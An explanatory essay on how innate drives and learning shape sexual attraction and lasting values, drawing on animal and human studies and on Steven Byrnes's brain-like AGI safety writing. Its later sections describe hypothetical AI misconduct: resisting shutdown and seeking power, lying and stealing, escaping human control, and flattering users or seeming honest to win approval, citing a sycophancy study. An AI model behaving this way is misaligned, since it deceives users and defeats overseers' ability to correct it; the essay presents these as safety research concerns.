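Kendrick (2002), in *Is having a good parent more important than having good genes?*, explains how the experiment separated a mother's influence from familiarity. The fostered animals lived in mixed flocks, so they saw their own species every day, and some grew up with a sibling of their own species. Once mature, they chose between tethered males and females of both species. The fostered males almost always chose females of their foster mother's species. The fostered females also shifted toward their foster mother's species,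 but chose the two species about equally. Sheep and goats in the same flocks that had not been fostered chose only their own species.

The researchers then moved the fostered animals to flocks of their own species. *Sex differences in the influence of mothers on the sociosexual preferences* (2001) reports that the males' preferences had hardly changed after three years, while the females switched to mating only with their own species within one or two years.

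So either male sheep have no built-in detector that responds only to sheep, or early experience can outweigh it. Males fostered by another species did sometimes mate with their own, especially when they had no other option, so the features that make ewes attractive still had some effect on them. Sexual attraction seems to start from a crude innate cue, with the details learned, as when a gosling learns to follow a boot.

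Fostering changed which species the animals were attracted to, but not which sex. Males and females had both bonded with a mother, yet the males later preferred females and the females mated with males.

### Scents, jackets and boots

Sexual experience can also shape attraction. In a series of experiments, James Pfaus and colleagues let male rats mate repeatedly with females that carried an artificial scent. *The role of orgasm in the development and shaping of partner preferences* describes how the researchers painted almond or lemon odour on the back of a female's neck and around her genitals. Later, each male had access to two receptive females, only one of them scented. Males trained with scented females ejaculated first, and more often, with the scented female, while males trained with unscented females ejaculated more with the unscented one.

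Quintana and colleagues explain that this works even with cadaverine, a smell of rotting flesh that rats normally avoid. It doesn't work if the rats receive naloxone, a drug that blocks the brain's own opioids, during training. Males given naloxone each time they mated with a scented female later preferred unscented females, although they had ejaculated normally. This fits Byrnes's model well, since an internal signal drives the learning and the scent doesn't become attractive if that signal is blocked.

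The first experience matters most. A single mating with an unscented female prevented ten later matings with scented females from producing a preference.

The researchers also tried a rodent jacket, a small harness, in place of the scent. When females wore it in every training session, males showed only a trend towards preferring it, and females trained with jacketed males showed no preference. In a second experiment, only receptive partners wore the jacket, and both sexes came to prefer a partner in a jacket. So rats learn which cues predict sex, rather than simply becoming attached to whatever is present during it.

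In *Somatosensory conditioning of sexual arousal and copulatory behavior in the male rat* (2013), male rats wore a jacket during their first matings. When the researchers removed it, significantly fewer copulated to ejaculation, and those that did took longer. The researchers propose this as a model of how fetishes develop.

Attempts to condition sexual arousal in humans have had modest effects. Rachman (1966) showed three men a slide of boots just before slides of nude women. They began to respond to the boots alone, reaching five responses in a row after 30, 65 and 24 trials, but the response could be extinguished. *Pavlovian conditioning of sexual interests in human males* (1998) reports a test with a comparison group. Ten men saw a picture of a moderately attractive woman 11 times, each time paired with an arousing video, and their arousal to the picture rose by 10%. In ten men who saw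 only the picture, it fell by 11%. Part of that gap is due to boredom in the second group. Evidence from rats also suggests that adults with years of sexual experience may be poor subjects for these experiments.

### People who grow up together

Early experience can also prevent attraction. The Finnish anthropologist Edvard Westermarck proposed in 1891 that people who live closely together as small children later feel no desire for each other, whether or not they are related. This would protect against inbreeding without any gene having to encode the concept of a sibling.

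The best evidence for the Westermarck effect comes from Taiwan, where poor families often adopted a baby girl, raised her with their son and later married the two. In 1970, Arthur Wolf compared 132 of these marriages with 171 in which the bride had joined the family as an adult. Divorce or adultery occurred in about 46% of the marriages with adopted brides and 11% of the others. The adopted brides also had fewer children. Critics pointed out that families often treated adopted girls badly, which could ruin a marriage even without the Westermarck effect. Wolf answered that the effect was strongest in girls who had arrived before the age of about three, and mistreatment doesn't obviously explain that.

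The other famous case is the Israeli kibbutz, where children of the same age grew up together in communal houses. In 1971, Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 marriages and found none between people who had been together continuously for their first six years. But women often marry men a few years older, and young Israelis meet many new people in the army, so marriages between classmates would have been uncommon anyway. In 2009, Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai interviewed 60 people raised this way. Many remembered being attracted to someone in their group, and few reported any aversion. The lack of marriages may have had social causes, though a weak aversion that is easy to override would also fit the evidence.

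Byrnes's third hypothesis would predict some loss of attraction to people you have always known, because they are unlikely to give you a jolt of arousal. But that loss should happen at any age, and Wolf's results point to a special period in early childhood. This looks more like imprinting with the opposite effect, in which a cue trains a recogniser for one person and the recogniser suppresses attraction. In 2007, Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides reported a plausible cue, seeing your mother care for a newborn. Older siblings who had seen this were strongly averse to the thought of sex with the younger sibling, however long they had lived together. Younger siblings can't have seen their older siblings as newborns, and their aversion was stronger the longer they had shared a home.

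### Boys raised as girls

If early experience can change the species a ram prefers, it might also change the sex a person prefers. Nobody could test this deliberately, but doctors have unintentionally come close. *Sexual Orientation, Controversy, and Science* (Bailey, Vasey et al., 2016) reviews cases of people who were born male and whom doctors reassigned as girls in infancy. Some had lost the penis in a surgical accident, and others were born with a severe malformation of the pelvis. Their parents raised them as girls.

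The review found seven such people whose adult attractions were recorded, and all seven were mainly attracted to women. If upbringing determined orientation, most should have been attracted to men. The sample is small, and some of them may have sensed or learned that they weren't ordinary girls, but it's hard to see how that alone would produce the same result in all seven cases. The cases aren't evidence about women's orientation, which may develop differently.

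Sexual orientation need not be purely genetic even if it isn't learned. In the better twin studies that Bailey and colleagues reviewed, when one identical twin was gay, the other was too only about a quarter of the time. Each older brother also raises a man's chance of being gay by about a third, according to research that a reader of *Human sexuality as an interesting case study of alignment* cited. Anthony Bogaert found in 2006 that only brothers with the same biological mother have this effect, including those who grew up elsewhere, which suggests that the cause lies in the womb.

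Hormones also affect sexual preference in other mammals. In *Neural and Hormonal Basis of Opposite-Sex Preference by Chemosensory Signals*, castrated male rats temporarily showed the female-typical preference for the smell of other rats. *Who are you calling sheep* quotes a 2009 review in which 8–10% of rams were oriented towards males. But rams reared in all-male groups mount females less often, according to *Rearing bucks isolated from females affects negatively their sexual behavior when adults*, although contact with females before puberty makes no difference to bulls or boars. The 8–10% figure may therefore reflect both biology and farming practice.

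Byrnes takes all this to imply that something in the Steering Subsystem distinguishes the sexes. Detectors for bodies or voices could do this, and hormones before birth could determine which detectors connect to attraction. The arousal hypothesis doesn't help much, because although Byrnes lists heterosexuality among the things it might explain, his only explanation is that men tend to be taller.

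### Did evolution hit its target?

Millidge thinks evolution instills sexual desire remarkably well, given how crude its method is. Evolution can't control what a child sees and learns in its first decade, yet at puberty nearly everyone develops a strong desire that comes to focus on particular people. He argues that the mechanism must be simple, because hormones spread widely through the brain and can't rewire specific connections. The drive comes with hardly any skill at finding a partner, so people have to learn how.

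Millidge's interest comes from AI safety. He estimates that evolution succeeds in more than 95% of cases, and says he would be pretty happy if people could give an AI the right aims as reliably. He counts homosexuality, asexuality and unusual sexual interests as misses, meaning only that they don't lead to reproduction. Readers pointed out that sex also bonds people together, and that homosexuality might benefit relatives. Millidge replied that if so, evolution did even better than he had claimed.

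One objection is that children know more about romance than Millidge suggests, because they see it in films and hear about it from friends long before puberty. Millidge accepts that fiction matters, but thinks it mainly shapes the learned concept to which the innate reaction then attaches, which is close to Byrnes's view.

Millidge's 95% is a guess, and the right figure depends on what counts as a miss. In 2017, Christian Joyal and Julie Carpentier published a survey of 1,040 adults in Quebec. Nearly half said they were interested in at least one activity that psychiatrists class as paraphilic, such as voyeurism or fetishism, and about a third had tried one. Most of these people presumably also want ordinary sex, so they don't necessarily count against Millidge's figure. But the drive is clearly much less exact than 95% suggests.

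Fetishes also follow patterns. In 2007, Claudia Scorolli and colleagues counted the members of online fetish groups and found that feet and footwear were by far the most popular. If fetishes came only from whatever was nearby during early sexual experiences, pillow fetishes should be just as common. Byrnes notes that feet are ticklish and that people reflexively pull them back when something touches them, so the contact causes arousal. He makes a similar argument about pain and disgust, though he isn't sure that fetishes use the same circuit as attraction to a person.

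Contraception is a bigger problem for Millidge's claim. Women worldwide had about five children each in the 1950s and now have little more than two, although people still want sex. Millidge sees this as evidence of robustness, because the desire survived a huge change in its consequences. A reader objected that if evolution's goal is to spread genes, the desire is an imperfect stand-in for that goal, since contraception lets people satisfy one without serving the other.

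They disagree because they define success differently. Evolution favoured a kind of behaviour because it led to children, but genes could only build a circuit that detects certain cues. The table compares the three.

| | Does the person want what the circuit detects? | Is it the behaviour evolution favoured? | Does it lead to children? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex with contraception | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
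| Watching pornography | Yes | No | No |
| Attraction to one's own sex | Yes, if the circuit itself differs | No | Rarely |
| A learned fetish for boots | No | Sometimes | Sometimes |

The drive has done badly at producing children since reliable contraception appeared. Millidge is mostly right if success means the behaviour itself, at least until something replaces partners. He thinks pornography has had surprisingly little effect so far, but expects that fully realistic virtual sex might change this. One reader would count even that as a success, but this makes sense only if the aim is to satisfy the circuit. In 2020, Peter Ueda and colleagues reported that the share of American men aged 18 to 24 who had had no sex in the past year rose from 19% around 2001 to 31% around 2017, though they couldn't say how much of this, if any, was due to pornography.

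If success means wanting what the circuit detects, contraception and pornography don't count as failures, and only attraction to boots does. An attraction that fails by this standard can still succeed by another, such as fertility. In 2006, Hakan Cetinkaya and Michael Domjan trained male quail to copulate with a terrycloth object and then let them mate with real females. The trained males were slower and clumsier than untrained ones when they had just been with the object, but they fertilised a larger proportion of the eggs.

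## How drives become lasting values, and how values change

Byrnes claims that every want starts with an innate drive. Hunger passes with a meal, but people stay vegetarians or patriots for decades, so the model has to explain how brief rewards turn into lasting commitments.

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes distinguishes learning that updates what a person knows from learning that updates what a person wants. Both continue throughout life. Hearing that the capital of Uganda is Kampala adds to what you know without changing what you want. Wants change through credit assignment, as when Byrnes came to want prinsesstårta after one bite. This process can also remove a desire, as when someone with depression stops enjoying a hobby and then stops wanting to do it.

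Byrnes's general rule is that people want to do something either because it has regularly come just before an innate reward and still does, or because they are consciously thinking of a goal it leads to, as when someone goes upstairs to get a sweater. On this account, a lasting value therefore usually needs a continuing source of reward. For many values, Byrnes thinks that source is other people's approval, real or imagined.

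### Two ways to become a wine connoisseur

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes describes two ways a man called Bob might become a proud wine connoisseur.

On the "person-first" route, Bob admires people who love wine, such as his best friends or a favourite celebrity. When he talks about wine, his friends look pleased, and Approval Reward makes this feel good. Later, he can get a weaker version of this reward by imagining their reaction. Knowing about wine becomes part of how he sees himself.

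On the "desire-first" route, Bob already loves drinking wine. When he meets someone who talks about it enthusiastically, the conversation excites him, and some of that excitement becomes admiration for the person. That person's good opinion now matters to Bob, and he can win it, in reality or in his imagination, by being a connoisseur.

Byrnes suspects that a further mechanism helps on the desire-first route. He leans towards some kind of "cross-talk" between thoughts, in which Bob's own pleasure in wine presumably affects his sense of how other people feel. He used to think that people who love something falsely assume everyone else does too, so Bob would expect approval whenever he talked about wine. If the mechanism were a false belief, an intelligent person would eventually correct it and might lose the value, whereas cross-talk could last. Byrnes is still quite uncertain about how cross-talk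 works.

Most cases probably mix the two routes. Byrnes attributes his own scrupulous honesty mainly to the desire-first route. He hates feeling confused and loves understanding things, and he thinks this grew into pride in being clear and correct in front of others.

The psychologist Theodore Newcomb's 1930s study of Bennington College supports the person-first route. Most students at this American women's college came from conservative families, and most teachers were liberal. In 1936, 62% of first-year students preferred the Republican candidate for president, compared with 15% of third- and fourth-year students. Those who cared most about their standing in the college tended to become the most liberal. When Newcomb's team interviewed the women again in the early 1960s, most were still liberal, and many had married men who agreed with them. This fits Byrnes's rule that a value lasts while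 something keeps rewarding it, but the women may also have chosen those husbands because their values were already settled.

The desire-first route has no comparable evidence. To test it, researchers would have to measure people's tastes first and then see whether those tastes predicted whom they came to admire.

### Pride when nobody is watching

In Byrnes's account, pride comes from imagined approval, so the audience doesn't have to be present or even exist. Some people care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and in the cartoon character's case the reason can hardly be a hope of favours.

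Byrnes also uses imagined approval to explain why people see some desires as part of themselves and others as temptations. Suppose a woman likes both reading in bed and walking alone outdoors. If her friends admire walkers and look down on readers, she may say she meant to go for a walk but got stuck in a silly book. If her friends are bookish, she may say she meant to read but was too restless. Byrnes thinks this happens because imagining yourself doing something is close to imagining how you look to others. The valence of "I'm someone who goes for walks" therefore depends heavily on what her friends admire, even if the walk would feel the same.

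This could explain why people's ideals are often simpler than their behaviour. Hunger, tiredness and many other drives affect what people do, but the wish to be admired has an outsized effect on what they want to want. In an example Byrnes borrows from the blogger Scott Alexander, someone enjoys the thought of studying Swahili but not the studying, so they keep intending to study and never do it.

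Ordinary reinforcement learning shouldn't produce this kind of pride. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Byrnes imagines secretly pressing a reward button whenever he notices his robot following a rule. He expects the robot to learn something like a desire to be noticed following rules. It wouldn't take pride in following them, because its reward depends on what he sees, not on what it thinks.

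Byrnes concludes that he mainly wants to live up to his image of himself as honest and correct. He takes seriously the possibility that people are honest only because they fear getting caught, because when he is tempted to lie, he pictures himself being caught and feeling ashamed. But he worries about this even when the other person wouldn't much mind the lie, and annoying people in public hardly bothers him if he is confident that he's right.

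Better evidence comes from an experiment with lost wallets, published in 2019. Alain Cohn and colleagues handed in more than 17,000 wallets at places such as banks and hotels in 40 countries, then counted how often staff contacted the owner. Staff did so for about 40% of the wallets with no money and 51% of those with about $13. People who cared only about money should have kept the fuller wallets more often. In follow-up surveys, people said that keeping a wallet with more money would feel more like stealing.

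People also care what others actually think of them. In 2006, Jason Dana and colleagues let volunteers divide $10 with a stranger, then offered them $9 to leave before the stranger learned about the game. About a third took the offer, although they could have stayed and kept all $10. Hardly anyone took it when the stranger would never find out where the money came from. These volunteers seem to have been avoiding the stranger's disappointment, since they could have felt selfish whether or not the stranger found out.

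The psychologists Daniel Sznycer and Leda Cosmides also think that pride works as a reward. In a 2018 article by Andrea Estrada on the University of California, Santa Barbara's news site, Sznycer calls pride "an internal reward" that draws people towards acts others value. Cosmides argues that people need to estimate in advance what will bring approval, rather than just act and find out afterwards. In ten small-scale societies, the pride people expected to feel about an act closely matched how highly others in their community would regard someone who did it. Byrnes would predict the same match. But he explains pride as the result of learned predictions feeding a more general social circuit, whereas Sznycer and Cosmides treat it as an adaptation in its own right.

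It's unclear how long pride can last on imagination alone. Byrnes notes that people's thinking or behavior can go badly wrong when they have no social contact or have unchecked power over others. Perhaps imagined approval needs an occasional reminder of what real approval and disgrace are like. He mentions Lee Kuan Yew as a possible counterexample. Lee led Singapore for about 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble, though Byrnes admits that Lee's power wasn't absolute.

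### How values come apart from rewards

Repeated rewards tend to bring a person's desires closer to the reward function, but people can prevent this. Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to get addicted, and his brain would probably learn to want nicotine if he smoked. Similarly, a man who has spent years working for nuclear disarmament would refuse a drug that would make him content with the world as it is.

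The same can happen without any plan. A learned fear of spiders can keep confirming itself, so it may persist even after thousands of encounters with harmless garden spiders.

Byrnes uses "over-sculpting" for learning that fits desires too closely to the reward function. The learner then exploits the reward function's mistakes. For example, if human praise is part of the reward, the learner might force people to praise it. "Under-sculpting" is learning that stops too early or leaves out too many situations. Desires then depend heavily on the learner's earliest experiences and may not apply sensibly to new situations.

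His 2026 notes describe two related dilemmas. He calls one the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". Suppose some signal marks things as good or bad, or honest or dishonest, and trains a learner's gut reactions:

- If the reactions keep updating, the learner will eventually meet situations in which the signal no longer marks what it was meant to. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once someone optimises for it.
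- If the reactions stop updating, the learner's understanding of the world still changes. The old reactions remain attached to concepts that no longer mean what they used to.

Attitudes to in vitro fertilisation (IVF) illustrate why it is a problem if values stop changing. If someone's unease about "unnatural" births had become fixed before the first IVF baby was born in 1978, meeting healthy children conceived by IVF would have taught them new facts but left the unease unchanged.

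Byrnes calls the other the "value drift dilemma". If people don't lock in any of their current values, nobody can predict what they will want after radical changes in technology and knowledge, and they might even stop thinking torture is bad. But if they do lock values in, they rule out some moral progress. For example, a society that had locked in the common moral views of 1700 would still accept slavery. The fixed values may also be brittle in a very different world.

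Byrnes says he kept rejecting one approach after another because he dislikes both options in each dilemma. He now regards the dilemmas as facts of life that humanity would face even if advanced AI were impossible. If he has to choose, he mostly prefers to keep updating values, as people already do, rather than lock them in. He adds that an intelligent agent can use foresight to preserve the values it considers important.

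When people meet something new, they can imagine it from several angles and notice how each one makes them feel. This lets their innate social reactions influence their judgment, which gives them some protection against judging it badly. They may still do so, since the reactions may conflict or depend on which angle they consider.

Byrnes has also corrected his earlier view of what under-sculpting can do. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he imagined an all-powerful being called Omega who offers him a button. On the first day, pressing it would put a speck of dust in the eye of an alien he could never meet and prevent 100,000 people from catching HIV. He would press it. The offers get worse every day, and by the tenth, the button would destroy a planet with billions of happy aliens in exchange for a small bubble tea for his spouse. He would refuse, even though nobody would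 ever know.

A simple reward learner might learn from the early offers that pressing the button is rewarded, and keep pressing. Byrnes explained his own refusal partly by under-sculpting. When others are present, people learn whom to feel compassion for, and he thinks this learning pauses when those others are absent. People therefore don't unlearn compassion just because ignoring a distant victim has no consequences.

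In 2026, he wrote that the example wasn't wrong, but that he had linked under-sculpting too closely to kindness. He now thinks he refuses mainly because his reward depends on how he believes the aliens feel. Pausing the updates doesn't by itself make anyone kind, and is more likely to leave a person phobic or risk-averse.

One reader thought that at least 1–5% of people would keep pressing Omega's button, and that fear of punishment and dependence on others do more than social instincts to keep people decent. Byrnes agreed. He uses human kindness to show that such motivation is possible, but doesn't claim that it is common.

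### Habits, concepts or drives

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory starts from much the same picture of the brain. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, gives the example of seeing a friend smile. The smile is rewarding, so credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. This leaves a "friendship-shard", a learned influence that pushes the person to spend time with the friend when the friend is nearby. On this theory, a person's values are many such shards, each active in certain situations. Turner says most shards optimise only in the sense that a bacterium or a thermostat does, and he doesn't think of them as little agents.

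Millidge puts more weight on language and culture. He argues that once someone is fed and warm, innate rewards do little to determine what they do next. The brain can then guide behavior by learning to value abstract concepts such as justice, which it has already learned from language and from observing the world. When Millidge calls values "linguistic", he mostly means these high-level concepts in the cortex, which words usually match fairly well. Byrnes had objected that people can't be valuing the words themselves, because they easily value one meaning of an ambiguous word and not the other.

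Turner, Millidge and Byrnes disagree less than they seem to on several points. Turner says he knows of no neuroscience that he and Byrnes disagree about. Millidge accepts that gaining status is innately rewarding, even to someone who isn't hungry or cold. Byrnes accepts that people can value integrity for its own sake, and feel some pull towards it even when they are sure they won't be caught.

A reader of Byrnes's 2025 post disagreed with him about how much culture can add to innate drives, arguing that much of morality comes from culture and explicit reasoning. The reader's evidence was that for most of history, people lived alongside slaves without objecting to slavery, and that hardly anyone before the 18th century thought like a utilitarian, who counts everyone's welfare equally, yet some people now feel this viscerally. Byrnes replied that people absorb culture because their drives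 make them want to, especially from people they admire. He also thinks every moral movement draws on some innate feeling, such as compassion, spite or curiosity, so a cause that appeals to no such feeling, such as making trees have an even number of leaves, attracts no movement.

The leaves example is a good argument that drives limit which values can spread. But people in every society can feel compassion and spite, so drives alone don't explain why opposition to slavery spread when it did. Byrnes accepts that the outcome is complicated and perhaps not fully determined by human nature. Researchers could test the two views by studying people who adopt a moral principle after reading an argument for it. If Byrnes is right, the principle should rarely last unless it connects to an innate feeling or to someone whose approval they want.

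Byrnes also disagrees with shard theory about how much early experience matters. In shard theory, values that form early can lead people to avoid experiences that would change those values, so the order of experiences matters a lot. Byrnes accepts that this happens but thinks it is the exception. A mouse that has learned to expect cheese after a certain smell will usually stop expecting it if the cheese no longer comes. By the same reasoning, adults' desires should depend mostly on their innate drives and current surroundings, and only a little on their childhood.

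### Why values run in families

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected to shard theory in 2022. He argued that human values are heritable, and that this is hard to explain if everyone builds values from scratch using a few crude rewards.

Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that genetic differences account for. Researchers often estimate it from twins. Identical twins share essentially all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average about half of those that vary between people. If both kinds of twins have equally similar environments, a rough estimate is:

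h² = 2(r_identical − r_fraternal)

Here h² is the heritability, and each r is the correlation between twins' scores. If the correlation is 0.50 for identical twins and 0.30 for fraternal twins, heritability is 2 × 0.20 = 0.40. This doesn't mean that genes cause 40% of any one person's values.

In 1990, Thomas Bouchard and colleagues reported that religiosity scores correlated at 0.49 for identical twins raised apart and 0.51 for identical twins raised together. For other social attitudes, the correlations were 0.34 and 0.28. So growing up in the same home seemed to make little difference.

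Byrnes's model can explain this without genes that encode religious or political beliefs. Genes can make one person more fearful and another more curious, or make approval more rewarding. Each person then tries different ways of living and tends to keep those that feel good. Two people with similar drives may end up with similar values even if they grow up in different homes. Byrnes now wants to test this idea against personality research by trying to explain differences between people as differences in the strength of their drives.

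Turner similarly accepts that evolution can favour genes that tend to make people care more about their own group. He denies only that genes can wire a learned concept such as death directly to a reaction. Miller replied that scientists can't trace how genes build a hand either, but nobody concludes that genes can't build one. The comparison is weak, because a hand has much the same structure in everyone, whereas the neurons that represent a learned concept may differ from person to person.

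Miller's evidence counts against any theory in which genes hardly affect values, but neither Turner nor Byrnes holds such a theory. Byrnes also rejects the idea that innate rewards are few and crude. He guesses, with low confidence, that a reasonably complete description of the human hypothalamus would take a few thousand lines of simplified computer code. Twin studies can't show whether genes affect values through the strength of drives or through innate circuits for particular values, because both would make identical twins alike.

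In 2005, John Alford and colleagues estimated from American twins that the heritability of overall conservatism was 0.43, but that of party identification was only 0.14. They attributed 22% of the variation in conservatism and 41% of the variation in party identification to the twins' shared upbringing. Byrnes's model should predict roughly this pattern, because a general outlook could depend on the strength of a person's drives, while people have to learn what the parties are.

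The result fits less well with Byrnes's claim that parents have no measurable lasting effect on their children's personality and values. He could answer that party affiliation is more like a label than a value. He does think culture can make a large difference, and says an identical twin of Nelson Mandela who spent his whole life among the Yanomami people of the Amazon would probably have had very different goals.

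### Did evolution align humans?

AI researchers often use human evolution to argue about whether a training process can control what a mind ends up wanting. In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that evolution had failed to control what humans want. Natural selection favoured apes that passed on their genes, but when humans became intelligent enough to understand this, they didn't make it their goal, and they invented condoms to have sex without reproducing.

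*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) argues that evolution succeeded in aligning humans with reproduction. Humans are more than 10,000 times as numerous as a typical species of great ape. If intelligence usually made species lose interest in reproducing, there should be ruins left by other intelligent species that died out, but nobody has found any. The essay adds that some people consciously want descendants, such as nobles who cared about their bloodlines.

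These arguments combine two separate gaps. One is between reproductive fitness and the innate reward function. Sweet tastes are rewarding because they once indicated useful food, and they are still rewarding in a soft drink that damages the drinker's health. Someone who craves the drink wants what the reward function rewards, even though this no longer helps them reproduce.

The other gap is between the reward function and a person's values. Someone who refuses to try cigarettes doesn't want to smoke, though the reward function would lead them to want to if they smoked. This difference probably helps them survive.

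Soares compares fitness directly with what people want, so his argument doesn't separate the gap between fitness and reward from the gap between reward and learned values. Condom use is mostly evidence of the first gap, because people who use condoms still want sex. It is therefore weak evidence about whether learning can produce values that match a reward function.

The rival essay mostly uses population size as evidence, which doesn't measure either gap. A commenter also objected that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whether or not the species grows. For example, suppose a population is stable until a new gene gives its carriers 10% more offspring than non-carriers. As the gene spreads, it also lowers everyone's reproduction, by 20% once the whole species has it. Carriers always have more offspring than non-carriers, so the gene takes over.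 Reproduction is then 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 of its original level, and the population shrinks by 12% each generation.

The essay's author replied that selection between larger groups works against such genes, and that humans are successful by any reasonable measure. The size of the human population shows that intelligence hasn't made humans extinct so far, but not that people's values match what natural selection favours. Even people who want children often choose to have fewer than they could raise, so Soares is largely right about individual goals.

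Miller thinks people should be cautious about their chances of aligning an AI, because evolution took an enormous amount of trial and error to shape the brain's rewards. Byrnes replied that evolution solves every problem by trial and error, including ones that an engineer would find easy, so this isn't evidence either way about how hard alignment is.

Byrnes prefers to compare the training of a reinforcement-learning AI to one person's lifetime. Programmers write the AI's reward function, as genes specify a person's, and learning then shapes what the AI wants. In this comparison, the gap between reward and values matters most, but closing it completely wouldn't always be good. A person whose values matched her reward function perfectly might want, above all else, a drug that stimulated it directly.

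## What the model implies for designing AI motivations

Byrnes studies compassion and the wish for approval because he thinks programmers may one day have to choose the innate drives of a brain-like AGI, a hypothetical artificial general intelligence whose learning and motivation would work on the same principles as the brain's. The programmers could write any reward function into its source code. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes says nobody yet knows what reward function would make the AGI care whether people live or die.

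Byrnes wants reward function design to become a research field, and argued for it in a short talk that he published in 2025 as *We need a field of Reward Function Design*. The companion post, *Reward Function Design*, gives a reason for hope. On his model, people get all their motives from a reward function, and many people aren't ruthless. So at least one reward function seems able to produce agents that care about others.

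### What a programmer could put in

In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, Byrnes sorts the possible ingredients of a Steering Subsystem into three categories.

| Category | Examples | Do people have them? | Would an AGI have them by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: whatever general intelligence requires | Probably curiosity, and a drive to attend to language and human activity | Yes | Yes |
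| B: everything else in the human Steering Subsystem | Compassion, guilt, loyalty, disgust, hunger, fear of spiders | Mostly, but people vary | No |
| C: anything else a programmer might invent | A drive to raise a bank balance or design a better solar cell | No | Yes |

Byrnes thinks an AGI would need innate curiosity mainly at the start, before it had learned that new information is useful. Curiosity alone might leave it studying the shapes of clouds forever, so it would probably also need a drive to pay attention to people and language. A rough speech detector would be enough for that, and programmers can already build one.

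Byrnes bases his claim that social drives belong in category B largely on high-functioning sociopaths, a couple of whom he has known well. They understood language, science and themselves, and could carry out elaborate plans. Byrnes says anyone would call a machine with the same abilities an AGI. High-functioning sociopaths can also answer questions about honour and justice correctly, but the answers don't motivate them. He adds that autistic people, people with schizophrenia and a well-known patient without an amygdala all have general intelligence, although their social drives differ greatly.

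This is a good argument against the hope that compassion comes automatically with intelligence, but it's weaker evidence that intelligence needs no social drives. Byrnes says the sociopaths he knew were more interested in manipulating people than toys, and an interest in people may be part of how children learn to talk. He partly allows for this by putting attention to people in category A.

He expects researchers to build the learning algorithm first, add the category A drives, and leave compassion for later, because they can get impressive results without it and don't know how to program it. Category C offers an obvious way to make the system useful. A researcher building a money-making AI would probably reward it for increasing a bank balance. This would work until the AI was clever enough to borrow money or hack the bank's website.

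An AGI that cared only about the balance would also have a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it couldn't increase the balance afterwards. Many different long-term goals create the same reasons to gain power and avoid shutdown, a pattern AI safety researchers call instrumental convergence. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes concludes that a superintelligence would by default lie and steal whenever doing so benefited it, and wouldn't care who died.

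Jeff Hawkins isn't worried about this because, in Byrnes's paraphrase, he is trying to copy only the neocortex, which by itself would be as harmless as a map lying on a table. Byrnes replies that nobody plans to build a cortex on its own. An AGI would need some Steering Subsystem, so its safety would depend on what the programmers put in it. If the rest of the model is right, this reply is hard to reject.

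### The 2026 proposal

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* starts from a scenario in which one group has already built a powerful, ruthless brain-like AGI. Other groups are at most a year or two behind, and attempts to halt development have failed. The programmers ask Byrnes what reward function to use.

He would start with human social drives but leave some out. The AGI would have Sympathy Reward, so that it wanted people to be happy, and Approval Reward, so that it wanted them to think well of it. It wouldn't have the rewards that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or want to pick a fight. The simplest way to remove these would be to make the friend-or-enemy setting always positive. F could then never be negative in the simplified formula for social reward, R = A × F × P, so nobody's misery could be rewarding.

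Byrnes doesn't think an AGI would need spite to stand up to bullies, because it could work out that stopping them helps their victims. He is less sure that removing a major emotion would be harmless. In the brain circuit he proposes, people interpret others' feelings using concepts learned from their own feelings, so an AGI that had never felt spite might misread spiteful people. He suggests that it might need a very low level of spite, perhaps only during training.

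The AGI he hopes to get is a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". It could read every book and website but not change them. Its job would be to work out how the world could protect itself from dangerous AI, and to explain the options to people, who would then decide. Byrnes says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but he likes the alternatives even less:

- An AGI could solve one self-contained engineering problem, but the solution would have to protect the world from everyone else's AGI. One common suggestion is to scan human brains and run them on computers. Byrnes thinks this might require injectable nanobots, which would be a long shot even for a superintelligence.
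- An AGI could deal with the threat by itself. Byrnes thinks this would work, but the AGI would almost certainly escape human control, and the future would depend on its idea of what is good.
- An AGI could help people with whatever they were already doing. Most people aren't working on this threat, and Byrnes expects an assistant that wants to please them to become a flatterer.

Byrnes wants the AGI to be honest out of pride, which would develop the way a person's strong liking for something becomes part of their self-image. The AGI would innately dislike confusion and enjoy understanding. These drives wouldn't make it safe by themselves, since any agent with goals has reasons to avoid confusion. But he hopes that, together with the social rewards, they would lead the AGI to take pride in telling people the truth.

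He thinks the other route to pride, through admiration for a particular person, is less promising. Suppose the programmers make the AGI want the approval of a man called Hugh. Some of the things Hugh approves of will involve honesty, but all of them will involve Hugh expressing approval. The AGI would probably learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest, because Hugh's immediate reaction depends on how the AGI comes across.

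Language models provide some evidence for this. Companies train them partly on people's ratings of their answers. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that five AI assistants regularly told users what they wanted to hear, and that people sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one.

The evidence for the route Byrnes prefers is much weaker, because his main example is himself. He admits that the route may appeal to him because it is familiar. He also calls the mechanism "crazy and convoluted", and says he would never have thought of it without the human example. When he is pessimistic, he doubts that anything so complicated would survive new technologies and huge differences in power. When he is optimistic, he thinks that there may be a simpler principle behind it, and that the best plan probably won't be a copy of human psychology.

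An honest AGI could also be wrong, or people could ignore it when it is right. Byrnes points out that plenty of people with his temperament disagree with one another. He hopes an AGI could be better than any human at finding the truth and could earn trust by making accurate forecasts.

### Three ingredients

To give an AGI these social rewards, programmers would need three things. The first is a way for the reward function to recognise the AGI's learned concepts of emotions, which is the symbol grounding problem again. Byrnes considers three options.

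| Option | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the brain | The AGI has human-like emotions, and a predictor trained on them picks out its concepts of feelings | Programmers would have to build the emotions, and nobody has a full model of them |
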